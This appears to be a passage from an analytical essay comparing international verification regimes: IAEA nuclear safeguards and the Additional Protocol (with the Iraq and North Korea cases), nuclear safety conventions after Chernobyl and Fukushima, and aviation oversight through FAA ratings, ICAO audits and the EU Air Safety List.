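300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 360 = 40 kg unaccounted for

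An apparent loss of 40 kg is five significant quantities. If the overall measurement error is 1% of the year's throughput, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, twice the apparent loss. No one could then tell from the accounts whether terrorists had stolen the material, a government had diverted it to a weapons laboratory, or the measurements were wrong.

If the 80 kg is a standard deviation, about two-thirds of annual results fall within 80 kg of the true figure. To limit false alarms to one in every twenty years without theft, the IAEA can react only when the accounts show more than about 132 kg missing (1.645 × 80). A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for some 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before the chance of exceeding that threshold reached 95%.

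Taking stock every month would reveal a sudden large theft much sooner. Only about 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity. A thief could still take 3 kg a month, which is well within the monthly error and adds up to 36 kg in a year. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg for the year, but a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every time, and twelve such errors add up to the original 80 kg. The operator may also have to stop work for each count.

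The drafters knew about measurement error. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the amount of material unaccounted for together with the limits of accuracy. It also names containment and surveillance as important additions to the accounts, which in practice means seals that reveal tampering and cameras that record movements. Measurement error is a much smaller problem at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. It is the biggest problem at plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder, whose product is also the closest to being usable in a bomb.

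### Three kinds of inspection, and their limits

INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection, with different rules on access.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Normal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the opening report, later changes and international transfers | Places where the opening report, or inspections connected with it, indicate nuclear material; notified places for transfers | One week; 24 hours for transfers |
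| Routine | To check that reports, records and material agree | Agreed "strategic points" and the records | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants and stores; otherwise one week |
| Special | To follow up a reported loss or inadequate information | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

The IAEA may also make some routine inspections without warning, but the total time it spends on routine inspections is limited. The maximum for an ordinary reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 inspector-days a year multiplied by the square root of the annual throughput or stock in kilograms, whichever is larger, and this limit is never set below 450. The imaginary plant above could receive about 2,680 inspector-days (30 × √8,000), or nine inspectors each working 300 days a year. The consultants of 1946 had been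 told that a diffusion plant might need 300 inspectors. The two kinds of plant differ, but the gap suggests that governments were willing to accept only a much less intrusive system.

States kept other protections. A state can object to any inspector the IAEA proposes, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspection, the Board can take up the matter. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's staff. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets.

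The restriction to strategic points has the most serious consequences. These are the places where the IAEA and the state have agreed that inspectors can measure or watch the flow of material. A few well-chosen points may be enough at a declared plant, but a secret plant has none, and routine inspectors have no right to search the country for such plants. Special inspections were supposed to cover these cases, but the IAEA must first consult the state and then obtain its agreement to the visit. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitration. In urgent cases the Board can demand access at once, but the state must still let the inspectors in. Iraq's secret weapons programme later exposed this weakness, which the IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to reduce.

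The Board did gain one important power. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. It does not have to prove that the state has made a bomb or even that material has gone missing. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply more. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not this finding. A rule that required proof of diversion would have been close to useless, because the accounts of a large plant may never be conclusive and a government with something to hide can always obstruct inspection.

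### Who is exempt

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards on their own nuclear industries.

In 1967, before the treaty was finished, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a rule that required inspection only in countries without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Their concern was partly commercial, because Japanese and West German companies would have to open their plants to foreign inspectors while their American competitors would not. President Johnson responded that December by offering to put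 American civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, except for activities of direct significance to national security. The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement to do this in November 1977, and it took effect in December 1980.

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually concluded such arrangements, which a status list on Policy Commons calls voluntary offer agreements. The state decides which plants to offer, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. This partly addresses the commercial complaint but does nothing about the larger inequality, because an inspector who finds no diversion at a power station learns little about a country that openly makes bombs elsewhere. The treaty addresses that inequality through Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament but provides for no inspectors and sets no deadline.

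The exemption was unfair, but it probably made the treaty possible. The Baruch Plan would eventually have applied the same rules to everyone, and it failed largely because neither great power would risk disarming first. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could support strict inspection together, since almost all of it would take place in other countries.

India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the treaty, so Article III does not bind them. The older type of agreement still covers particular facilities in all three, often because a foreign supplier insisted on it. Such a country can run an inspected power reactor on imported fuel and an uninspected plutonium plant a few kilometres away without breaking any agreement with the IAEA.

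## 1986 to 2015: Nuclear safety stays national while weapons inspection widens

By the mid-1980s IAEA inspectors were counting nuclear fuel in dozens of countries, but they had no authority over the safety of the reactors that burned it. The IAEA Statute lets the agency write safety standards, but these bind only its own operations and the projects it assists, so a government that had built its own power stations could ignore them. Over the next thirty years, largely the same governments reformed both systems, accepting much more intrusive checks for secret weapons work while keeping reactor safety under national control.

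### Chernobyl and the duty to warn other countries

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected the fallout. Within five months governments had agreed on two treaties.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release of radioactivity could cross a border and endanger people there. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, and give them the data they need to predict where the fallout will go. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to. Under the second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a state can ask others for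 help. They decide whether to give it, and the state that asked directs the work on its own territory. The IAEA now runs an Incident and Emergency Centre to spread news of an accident quickly (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

Neither treaty covers how to build a reactor or provides for inspectors. But other countries can partly check compliance with the duty to notify, because a large release sets off radiation detectors abroad even if the government doesn't admit to it.

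### A safety treaty without inspectors

When communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe, Western governments grew worried about the old Soviet-designed reactors there. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It took effect on 24 October 1996 and had 77 parties by early 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). The convention covers land-based civil nuclear power stations, and its preamble commits the parties to general safety principles rather than detailed standards.

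Most duties under the Convention on Nuclear Safety concern the national system. Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator that can enforce the rules and is effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder has the main responsibility for safety. If a party cannot bring an old plant up to an acceptable level of safety, it should close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects in setting the date.

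The only international check is peer review. At least every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations and sends it to the others, whose regulators submit written questions. The parties then meet in Vienna and divide into groups, where each country presents its report, answers the questions and hears what its peers think it should improve. The debates are confidential. The review includes no plant visits, and the parties cannot find a country in breach at the meeting.

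This kind of review can work well between regulators who want to learn from one another, but it puts little pressure on a government that is content with a weak regulator. Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, despite the convention's rule on separation and four review meetings between 1999 and 2008.

### The Swiss amendment after Fukushima

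In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes (The Japan Times, 2015). In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a binding design rule to Article 18 of the convention. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces the text. States would have had to ensure that power stations were designed and built with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. A second, more expensive requirement was that the same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", so owners would have had to look for improvements to reactors designed decades earlier.

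In April 2014 a two-thirds majority of the parties present voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the Swiss proposal to amend the convention. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now the IAEA's Director General, prepared for the conference and found no consensus. The convention allows amendments to be adopted by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the parties had agreed to proceed only by consensus, so a few opponents could block the proposal. Even a successful vote would have bound only the states that later ratified the amendment, and Grossi told the conference that such a "two tiered" regime would be "a clear loss".

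The conference met for one day, 9 February 2015, and adopted a declaration instead of Switzerland's proposed amendment. The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". For new plants, these are close to what Switzerland wanted. For existing plants, states are to assess safety regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Parties also agreed to cover the principles in their national reports, where other regulators can question them.

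Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide in his agency's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that, without the support of the major nuclear-energy countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The second assessment seems more accurate. The declaration gives reviewers a better question to ask, but a government can answer that an upgrade is impracticable without breaking any rule.

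### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found that the fuel was there and the accounts balanced.

Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings, which were not among the agreed strategic points. Iraq was also building larger enrichment plants at undeclared sites. Its main method used powerful magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so foreign analysts were not looking for it. The American consultants of 1946 had worried about secret factories based on unknown principles,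 but Iraq used a method described in the published literature.

The programme came to light only because Iraq lost a war. After a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made intrusive inspection a condition of the ceasefire, and IAEA inspectors could go anywhere in the country. In June they photographed lorries carrying the enrichment magnets away from a military site, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, and the Board of Governors found a state in non-compliance for the first time. In September Iraqi officials held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents they had found on bomb design.

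The old inspections had some value. Iraq went to the expense of enriching its own uranium partly because inspectors would have noticed if its reactor fuel had disappeared. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash plan to make a single bomb from that fuel, and it admitted this only in 1995. The Gulf War interrupted the plan. Inspections six months apart might have detected such a diversion too late.

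Governments mainly learned that a state's nuclear accounts could be correct but incomplete. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could use special inspections to visit undeclared places, and it told states to submit the designs of new plants much earlier. Within a year North Korea had challenged the agency's power to carry out special inspections.

### How samples exposed North Korea's declaration

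North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its opening report, the government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, and said it had separated all of it in one experiment in 1990. At Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloths and took samples of its waste.

The samples could be dated because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero:

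**Americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1**

One year after separation, there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years there are about 10, and after three years about 16. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one experiment, every sample would have had roughly the same age. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium types in the waste did not match the declared plutonium either. North Korea had evidently made more than it admitted, but the laboratories could not tell from the samples whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

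Waste from the earlier work might have settled this. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon, which North Korea appeared to have disguised. It insisted that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, formally requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. The Board viewed the photographs in a closed session and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT.

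On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, concluded that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place, and reported the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In June 1994 the Board suspended most of the agency's assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA a few days later. According to a summary on Policy Commons, North Korea claimed a "special position" in which it no longer had to admit inspectors, while the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement was still in force.

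Special inspections have hardly mattered since. The agency had carried out one in Romania in 1992, but at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its communist predecessor had done. Demanding one from an unwilling government amounts to a public accusation, and the North Korean case showed that the government could refuse. The agency needed a way to visit undeclared places routinely.

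### What the Additional Protocol adds

The next reform came in May 1997, when the Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, attributes the reform to the cases of Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear bombs in secret and then dismantled them.

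First, the protocol expands what a state must declare. Besides its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, the state must describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear research, including research that uses no nuclear material. It must also give its nuclear plans for the next ten years and update most of this information annually. Iraq's programme had depended on factories and research laboratories of the kind the protocol covers.

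Inspectors also gain "complementary access", the IAEA's term for the right to go to any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Access elsewhere is more limited. Suppose a satellite photograph shows an unexplained building with a large electricity supply, far from any declared site. The agency would normally ask the government to explain it first. If the explanation were inadequate, inspectors could give 24 hours' notice and go there to take environmental samples, such as wipes from walls or soil from outside. They could inspect the building visually and with radiation detectors only if the samples did not resolve the question.

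Such samples are strong evidence because enrichment plants leak microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. A single particle of highly enriched uranium on a wall can show that the building was not an ordinary factory, although inspectors may still have to find out whether the particle arrived on imported equipment. The state may cover sensitive machinery and restrict access to protect commercial secrets, provided that inspectors can still answer their question. If the state cannot admit them to a place outside its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means. If it refuses outright, the matter goes to the Board, as before.

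The agency can begin this process itself, without waiting for one government to accuse another. Several treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region allow one party to trigger an inspection or fact-finding mission by complaining about another, and the IAEA may take part. No party had ever used these provisions, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

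The protocol does not necessarily mean more inspections. With more complete information about a country, the agency can list the ways that country might make a bomb, estimate how long each would take and concentrate on the quickest. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries, and that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

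### Who has accepted it

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline an additional protocol, but if it concludes one, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires it to include every measure in the model. The five nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures to include. Regional treaties can make the protocol compulsory, as the Central Asian treaty does for its parties.

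The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia joined the 144 in 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146. The agency has concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, a judgement that also covers undeclared material. It was still working towards that conclusion for another 63.

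The states without an additional protocol in force include some with serious nuclear programmes. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia do not appear in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists states whose protocols the Board has at least approved. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force, and applied it provisionally only from January 2016 to February 2021. The European Union calls the protocol part of "the current verification standard". Brazil rejects that description because it regards the protocol as voluntary, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

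A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia shows why the option to decline the protocol matters. In September 2026 Grossi said that the IAEA would gain powers over sensitive Saudi activities "very, very similar" to those in the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The text sent to the agency allows access at two or 24 hours' notice, but only on declared sites (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). Those notice periods match the protocol's, but the text omits access to undeclared sites, which Iraq's secret plants had shown to be necessary.

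### Why the two reforms differed

One explanation is that weapons programmes and reactor accidents create different incentives. A government building a bomb gains by hiding it, so other governments will want inspectors who can look for what it has not declared. A reactor accident hurts the operator's own country first, so the government has a reason to prevent one and can be frank with foreign experts. On this view, peer review suits safety but would be useless against a secret weapons programme.

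National reports alone would surely not work for weapons inspection, because a government hiding a weapons programme, as Iraq's did, could file a false one. Governments have more interest in making their own nuclear plants safe, but that interest is not always enough. Upgrades cost money now, while an accident may never happen, and part of the damage would fall abroad. Japan had strong reasons to protect Fukushima from a tsunami and failed to do so. The Soviet government tried to keep Chernobyl quiet even though its own citizens were in the most danger.

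A strong incentive to hide also does not always lead states to accept inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections, even though the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information.

Cost explains some of the difference. Of the 183 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in mid-2025, 99 had a protocol that suspends most of the usual requirements for countries with little or no nuclear material, so accepting inspectors costs them little. The Swiss amendment could have forced the owners of old reactors to rebuild parts of them, and Wanner said in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) that many countries feared "massive cost increases". Critics also argued that American industry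 had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima. But cost did not stop the European Union, which has many old reactors, from adopting a binding directive with a similar objective in July 2014. The directive softened the rule for existing plants, requiring only reasonably practicable improvements, and the EU already had institutions that could enforce a common law on its members.

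Industry resistance is a weaker explanation, because commercial objections from Japan and West Germany in the 1960s had not prevented weapons inspections. Opponents of the Swiss amendment also warned that national parliaments would take years to ratify it. The concern was reasonable, since the United States signed its own Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force only in 2009. But the United States had considered the result important enough to accept a long ratification.

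Great-power interests are the explanation that best fits the record. Weapons inspections fall mainly on other countries, and the nuclear-weapon states could support the Additional Protocol knowing that they would choose which measures applied to themselves. The Swiss amendment would have applied to about a hundred American reactors and to Russia's. Diplomats blamed Washington for derailing it, and Bloomberg reported that Russia opposed it too. The Saudi deal also supports this explanation, because the United States has long urged other countries to adopt the protocol but did not insist on it when it wanted to sell reactors to Saudi Arabia.

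Well over a hundred countries without nuclear weapons accepted the protocol, which great-power interest cannot explain. Many of them probably wanted assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and a neighbour's own report could not provide it. This kind of inspection is worth having because states have an incentive to hide weapons work, but whether they agree to it seems to depend more on who has to admit inspectors and pay for the changes.

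## 1990 to 2025: Aviation adds audits, and large markets add bans

Iraq had shown that a state's nuclear accounts could be correct and still leave out its secret plants. Aviation had a similar gap. Many governments that filed no differences under Article 38 fell short of ICAO's standards, although for decades other states had generally taken their silence as compliance. Some of these governments had never put the rules into their own law, and others had adequate laws but too few inspectors to apply them.

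These governments may have been unaware of their differences rather than hiding them. To identify a difference, a regulator needs staff who understand both the international standard and domestic practice, and a weak regulator may have none. Even now, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for finding and notifying their differences, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

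### The Avianca crash and the American ratings

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Controllers had kept it circling for more than an hour in bad weather. The crew said they were low on fuel but never declared an emergency, and American investigators mainly blamed the crew.

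The crash also drew attention to how little the United States knew about the supervision of the foreign airlines it admitted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had relied on each airline's home government to supervise it. In August 1992 the FAA set up a programme to check whether those governments were doing so. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* explains that the assessments cover a country's ability to apply ICAO's standards, not individual airlines.

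The United States did not need a new treaty for this, because Article 33 already allowed it to refuse certificates issued below the ICAO minimum. It was new, however, for a government to check systematically whether certificates met that minimum. A foreign airline must have a permit from the US Department of Transportation, and American regulations require it to meet ICAO's standards for commercial flights. According to the FAA, the department asks it before issuing a permit whether the airline's home regulator can certify and supervise the airline. The FAA normally sends a team to the country to decide.

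A country that passes is in Category 1. According to an FAA announcement (2019), a country goes into Category 2 if it lacks the necessary laws or if its regulator falls short in an area such as technical expertise, trained staff or record-keeping. The same announcement put Costa Rica in Category 2 after 23 years in Category 1. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add any. The penalty is therefore mild for an airline with an established network but severe for one that has yet to start flying to the United States.

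Colombia received a conditional Category 2 rating and began recertifying all its airlines to improve it. When FlightGlobal reported on the process, only Avianca and one other airline had been through it, and one interviewee believed that the rest, with their older fleets, would find it more expensive. By 2009 the FAA had placed 79 countries in Category 1 and 22 in Category 2 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

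### From voluntary assessments to compulsory audits

At ICAO's Assembly in 1992, other governments also expressed concern that some states seemed unable to supervise safety, according to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. ICAO responded in the mid-1990s by assessing states that asked for it and keeping the results confidential. This could help a regulator that wanted advice, but governments with serious problems to hide had little reason to request an assessment.

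On 2 October 1998 the Assembly made the audits compulsory from the start of 1999. Members also agreed that the audits should be used only for safety, because they feared that governments would exploit the results for commercial gain (FlightGlobal). The programme gave ICAO powers of verification, though Warwick, reporting from Montreal, called them its first "enforcement" powers. ICAO's auditors could record a failure, but they could not fine a regulator or ground an airline.

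ICAO's audits first covered the annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) calls these the most "exportable" activities, since a pilot licensed in one country may fly all over the world. In 2005 the audits expanded to every safety-related annex, and each member had to host an audit by the end of 2010. In 2006 the heads of national regulators agreed that the public should see the results, and anyone can now use ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* to compare a country with the world average.

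Since January 2013 ICAO has used what it calls continuous monitoring. It collects information from states between audits and chooses which to visit next by risk, considering each state's past results and amount of air traffic. By January 2025 it had carried out audits or related checks in 187 of its 193 member states. Those 187 states supervise 99% of international air traffic (ICAO).

### What "mandatory" means

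ICAO audits national regulators under the 1998 Assembly resolution A32-11, which directs it to audit every member, and a memorandum of understanding that each state signs with ICAO. In the memorandum, the state accepts duties such as answering ICAO's formal requests for information. The Chicago Convention itself does not give ICAO a right to inspect a national regulator.

Because the resolution did not amend the treaty, no parliament had to ratify it, and the programme could start three months after the vote. But a resolution binds reluctant governments less firmly than a treaty amendment would. A draft resolution in the 2004 paper only "urges" states to accept audits on the scheduled dates "as much as practicable". States postponed seven audits and other checks in 2025, and the plan reproduced by ICAO (2026) lists Canada among those states. Bahrain postponed its audit from December 2025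 to the following summer, and then postponed it again.

ICAO also publishes its audit schedule months ahead, whereas an IAEA inspector may give 24 hours' notice or less. Advance notice probably does less harm in aviation than it would in a search for secret weapons work, because a regulator can tidy its files in six months but can't recruit and train a staff of inspectors in that time.

Money limits the programme as well. ICAO proposed to spend $8.6 million from 2005 to 2007 on auditing about 32 countries a year, or roughly $90,000 per audit. It could not afford to employ all the auditors it needed, so it borrowed many from national regulators.

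### What the auditors look for

Before a visit, the state completes a questionnaire about its aviation industry and a checklist comparing its rules with ICAO's. A team of auditors then spends up to two weeks with the regulator, reading its procedures and records and asking officials for proof that they follow the procedures. The auditors organise their work around eight "critical elements" of a safety system.

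| Critical element | What the state should have | World average, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that lets inspectors reach aircraft, staff and records | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match the annexes | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | A regulator with enough people and money | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 63.2% |
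| 5. Technical guidance | Manuals, tools and safety information | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a pilot or airline may operate | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of those with licences | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with penalties if needed | 57.1% |

ICAO treats the first five elements as setting up a system and the last three as using it. The averages across 159 states are lowest for correcting known problems. About 40% of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, against an airline that fails to fix a fault in time.

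For each element, auditors work through standard questions, of which the 2020 edition contained 790 in total. If they cannot get enough evidence that the state complies, they mark the answer "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The state therefore has to prove that its system works, much as a government under nuclear safeguards can face consequences simply because the IAEA cannot verify its accounts.

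### Calculating a score

The effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to Country A, perhaps because it has no aircraft manufacturers. That leaves 700, and the auditors are satisfied on 483:

**483 ÷ 700 × 100 = 69%**

Every question counts equally, so two very different regulators can get the same score. Suppose 450 of the 700 questions concern laws, staff and guidance, and 250 concern licensing, surveillance and the correction of problems. Country A satisfies 400 of the first group and 83 of the second, while Country B satisfies 311 and 172. Both score 69% overall, but a passenger would be wise to prefer Country B, which scores 69% on the practical questions while Country A scores only 33%. ICAO calculates a separate score for the last three elements and puts it on its restricted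 online system.

Afterwards, the state sends ICAO a corrective action plan for the audit's findings and uploads evidence as it carries out the plan. ICAO checks the evidence on a follow-up visit or, for matters such as laws and written procedures, from its offices. If Country A writes 35 missing procedures and ICAO accepts them, its score rises to 518 ÷ 700, or 74%, even if no one has inspected another aircraft. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports 2,862 findings identified during 2025 and 985 closed.

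The world average was 62.5% in 2014 and reached 69% in 2025, according to a July 2026 ICAO announcement for the later figure. South Africa had a preliminary score of 95.12% in 2026 and ranked eighth in the world (African Pilot's *South Africa Ranks 8th Globally on Aviation Safety* (2026)). Nigeria rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a follow-up visit in April 2026. Scores for a single subject vary even more. That month, airport oversight scores in Asia and the Pacific ranged from 0.93% in Micronesia to 100% in Singapore.

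### Significant safety concerns

Most findings lead only to correspondence. ICAO raises a significant safety concern, however, when a state allows an airline, airport or other licence holder to operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to the state's regulator and to all other members, so that those members can decide for themselves whether to act. It stresses that the concern is about the regulator and does not mean that a particular airline is unsafe.

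Significant safety concerns are rare. ICAO raised only one new concern in 2025 (*Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly*, 2025). In April 2025, three African states had five between them, all involving the approach paths that pilots follow in poor visibility or the checking of the radio aids that guide them (*Significant Safety Concerns in the Region*, 2025). Zimbabwe had resolved a concern about its air navigation services by August 2026.

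### The European list

Europe's system also followed a crash. On 3 January 2004 an airliner belonging to Flash Airlines, an Egyptian charter company, crashed into the Red Sea, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the passengers had no easy way of knowing.

The European Union (EU) responded with Regulation 2111/2005, which created a common list of banned airlines, now called the EU Air Safety List. The European Commission published the first version in March 2006 and updates it with the help of safety experts from the member countries. They consider whether verified evidence, including from inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, shows serious deficiencies, and whether the airline and its home regulator are able and willing to correct them. An airline normally has a chance to defend itself before the Commission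 decides. The regulation also requires ticket sellers to tell passengers which airline will operate their flight.

The EU can ban one airline, restrict it to certain aircraft or ban every airline that a country certifies. In June 2025 it banned all airlines certified in Suriname and Tanzania. A full ban is harsher than an American Category 2 rating because it stops existing flights as well as new ones. But a banned airline may still sell seats on aircraft that it hires, with crew, from an airline that is not banned.

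ICAO had hoped to prevent this kind of duplication. Its 2004 draft resolution urged states to accept "the primacy" of ICAO's audits when they considered carrying out extra ones. The EU adopted its regulation the following year, and the United States kept its ratings. Neither would let ICAO's results decide which airlines could land at its airports, which is understandable because their citizens would be on the aircraft.

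### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its regulator, the Department of Civil Aviation, had certified airlines without checking them properly. Thailand reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria, and Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* mentions licensing and training among the problem areas. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that March. After Thailand missed a deadline to fix the problems, ICAO published a significant safety concern on 18 June.

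The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. Thai airlines could no longer start or expand services to the United States, even by selling seats on a partner's flights. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles route that October, so it no longer flew to the United States. On 10 December, the EU announced that it would not add any Thai airline to its list of banned airlines.

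Thailand replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), and made its airlines requalify for their certificates. In September 2017 CAAT suspended the international flights of a dozen airlines that had not yet requalified. ICAO withdrew the safety concern the next month.

Restoring the American rating took another seven and a half years. A reassessment that began in November 2024 produced 36 findings, according to CAPA. The FAA held its final assessment on 10–12 March 2025, and CAAT records that the two sides signed off the corrections on the last day. The FAA confirmed Thailand's return to Category 1 on 23 April. Thailand's transport minister expected the upgrade to help with flights to South Korea and Japan too, because both countries take account of the American rating (Public Relations Department of Thailand, *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard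 Status Has Been Upgraded*).

In 2017 the Thai government grounded its own airlines' international flights, which no ICAO official could have ordered. That is better evidence that the pressure worked than the arrival of United Airlines' first Los Angeles–Bangkok flight on 26 October 2025. CAAT (2025) presented the flight as a sign of renewed confidence, but Category 2 had restricted Thai airlines and had never stopped an American one from flying to Bangkok. The case also shows that a country can continue to face consequences long after it has fixed the most urgent problem.

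### Who judges, and who can afford to comply

Critics of the American and European systems object that governments with large markets have appointed themselves judges of other countries' aviation safety. The United States can shut a small country's airlines out of a valuable market, while a small country that found fault with the FAA would mostly hurt itself by banning American aircraft. A poor rating also punishes a well-run airline for its government's failings, and rival airlines may benefit, which is the commercial misuse that ICAO's members had tried to rule out in 1998.

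Defenders can reply that both systems judge foreign regulators by ICAO standards that those countries have agreed to, and that every state has the right to protect people in its own airspace. ICAO also audits the FAA, and one audit raised no significant safety concern at a time when American lawmakers were criticising the agency over its supervision of Boeing (The Air Current). These replies justify using ICAO's standards more than they justify having the United States and the EU apply them to other countries. In December 2015 the United States and the EU reached different decisions about the same Thai regulator within ten days, so they clearly have discretion in applying the standards.

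Poor and very small states complain instead that they lack the means to comply. ICAO reports that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because airlines pay better. Losing access to foreign markets does not help a state hire these staff and may reduce the revenue that would pay them.

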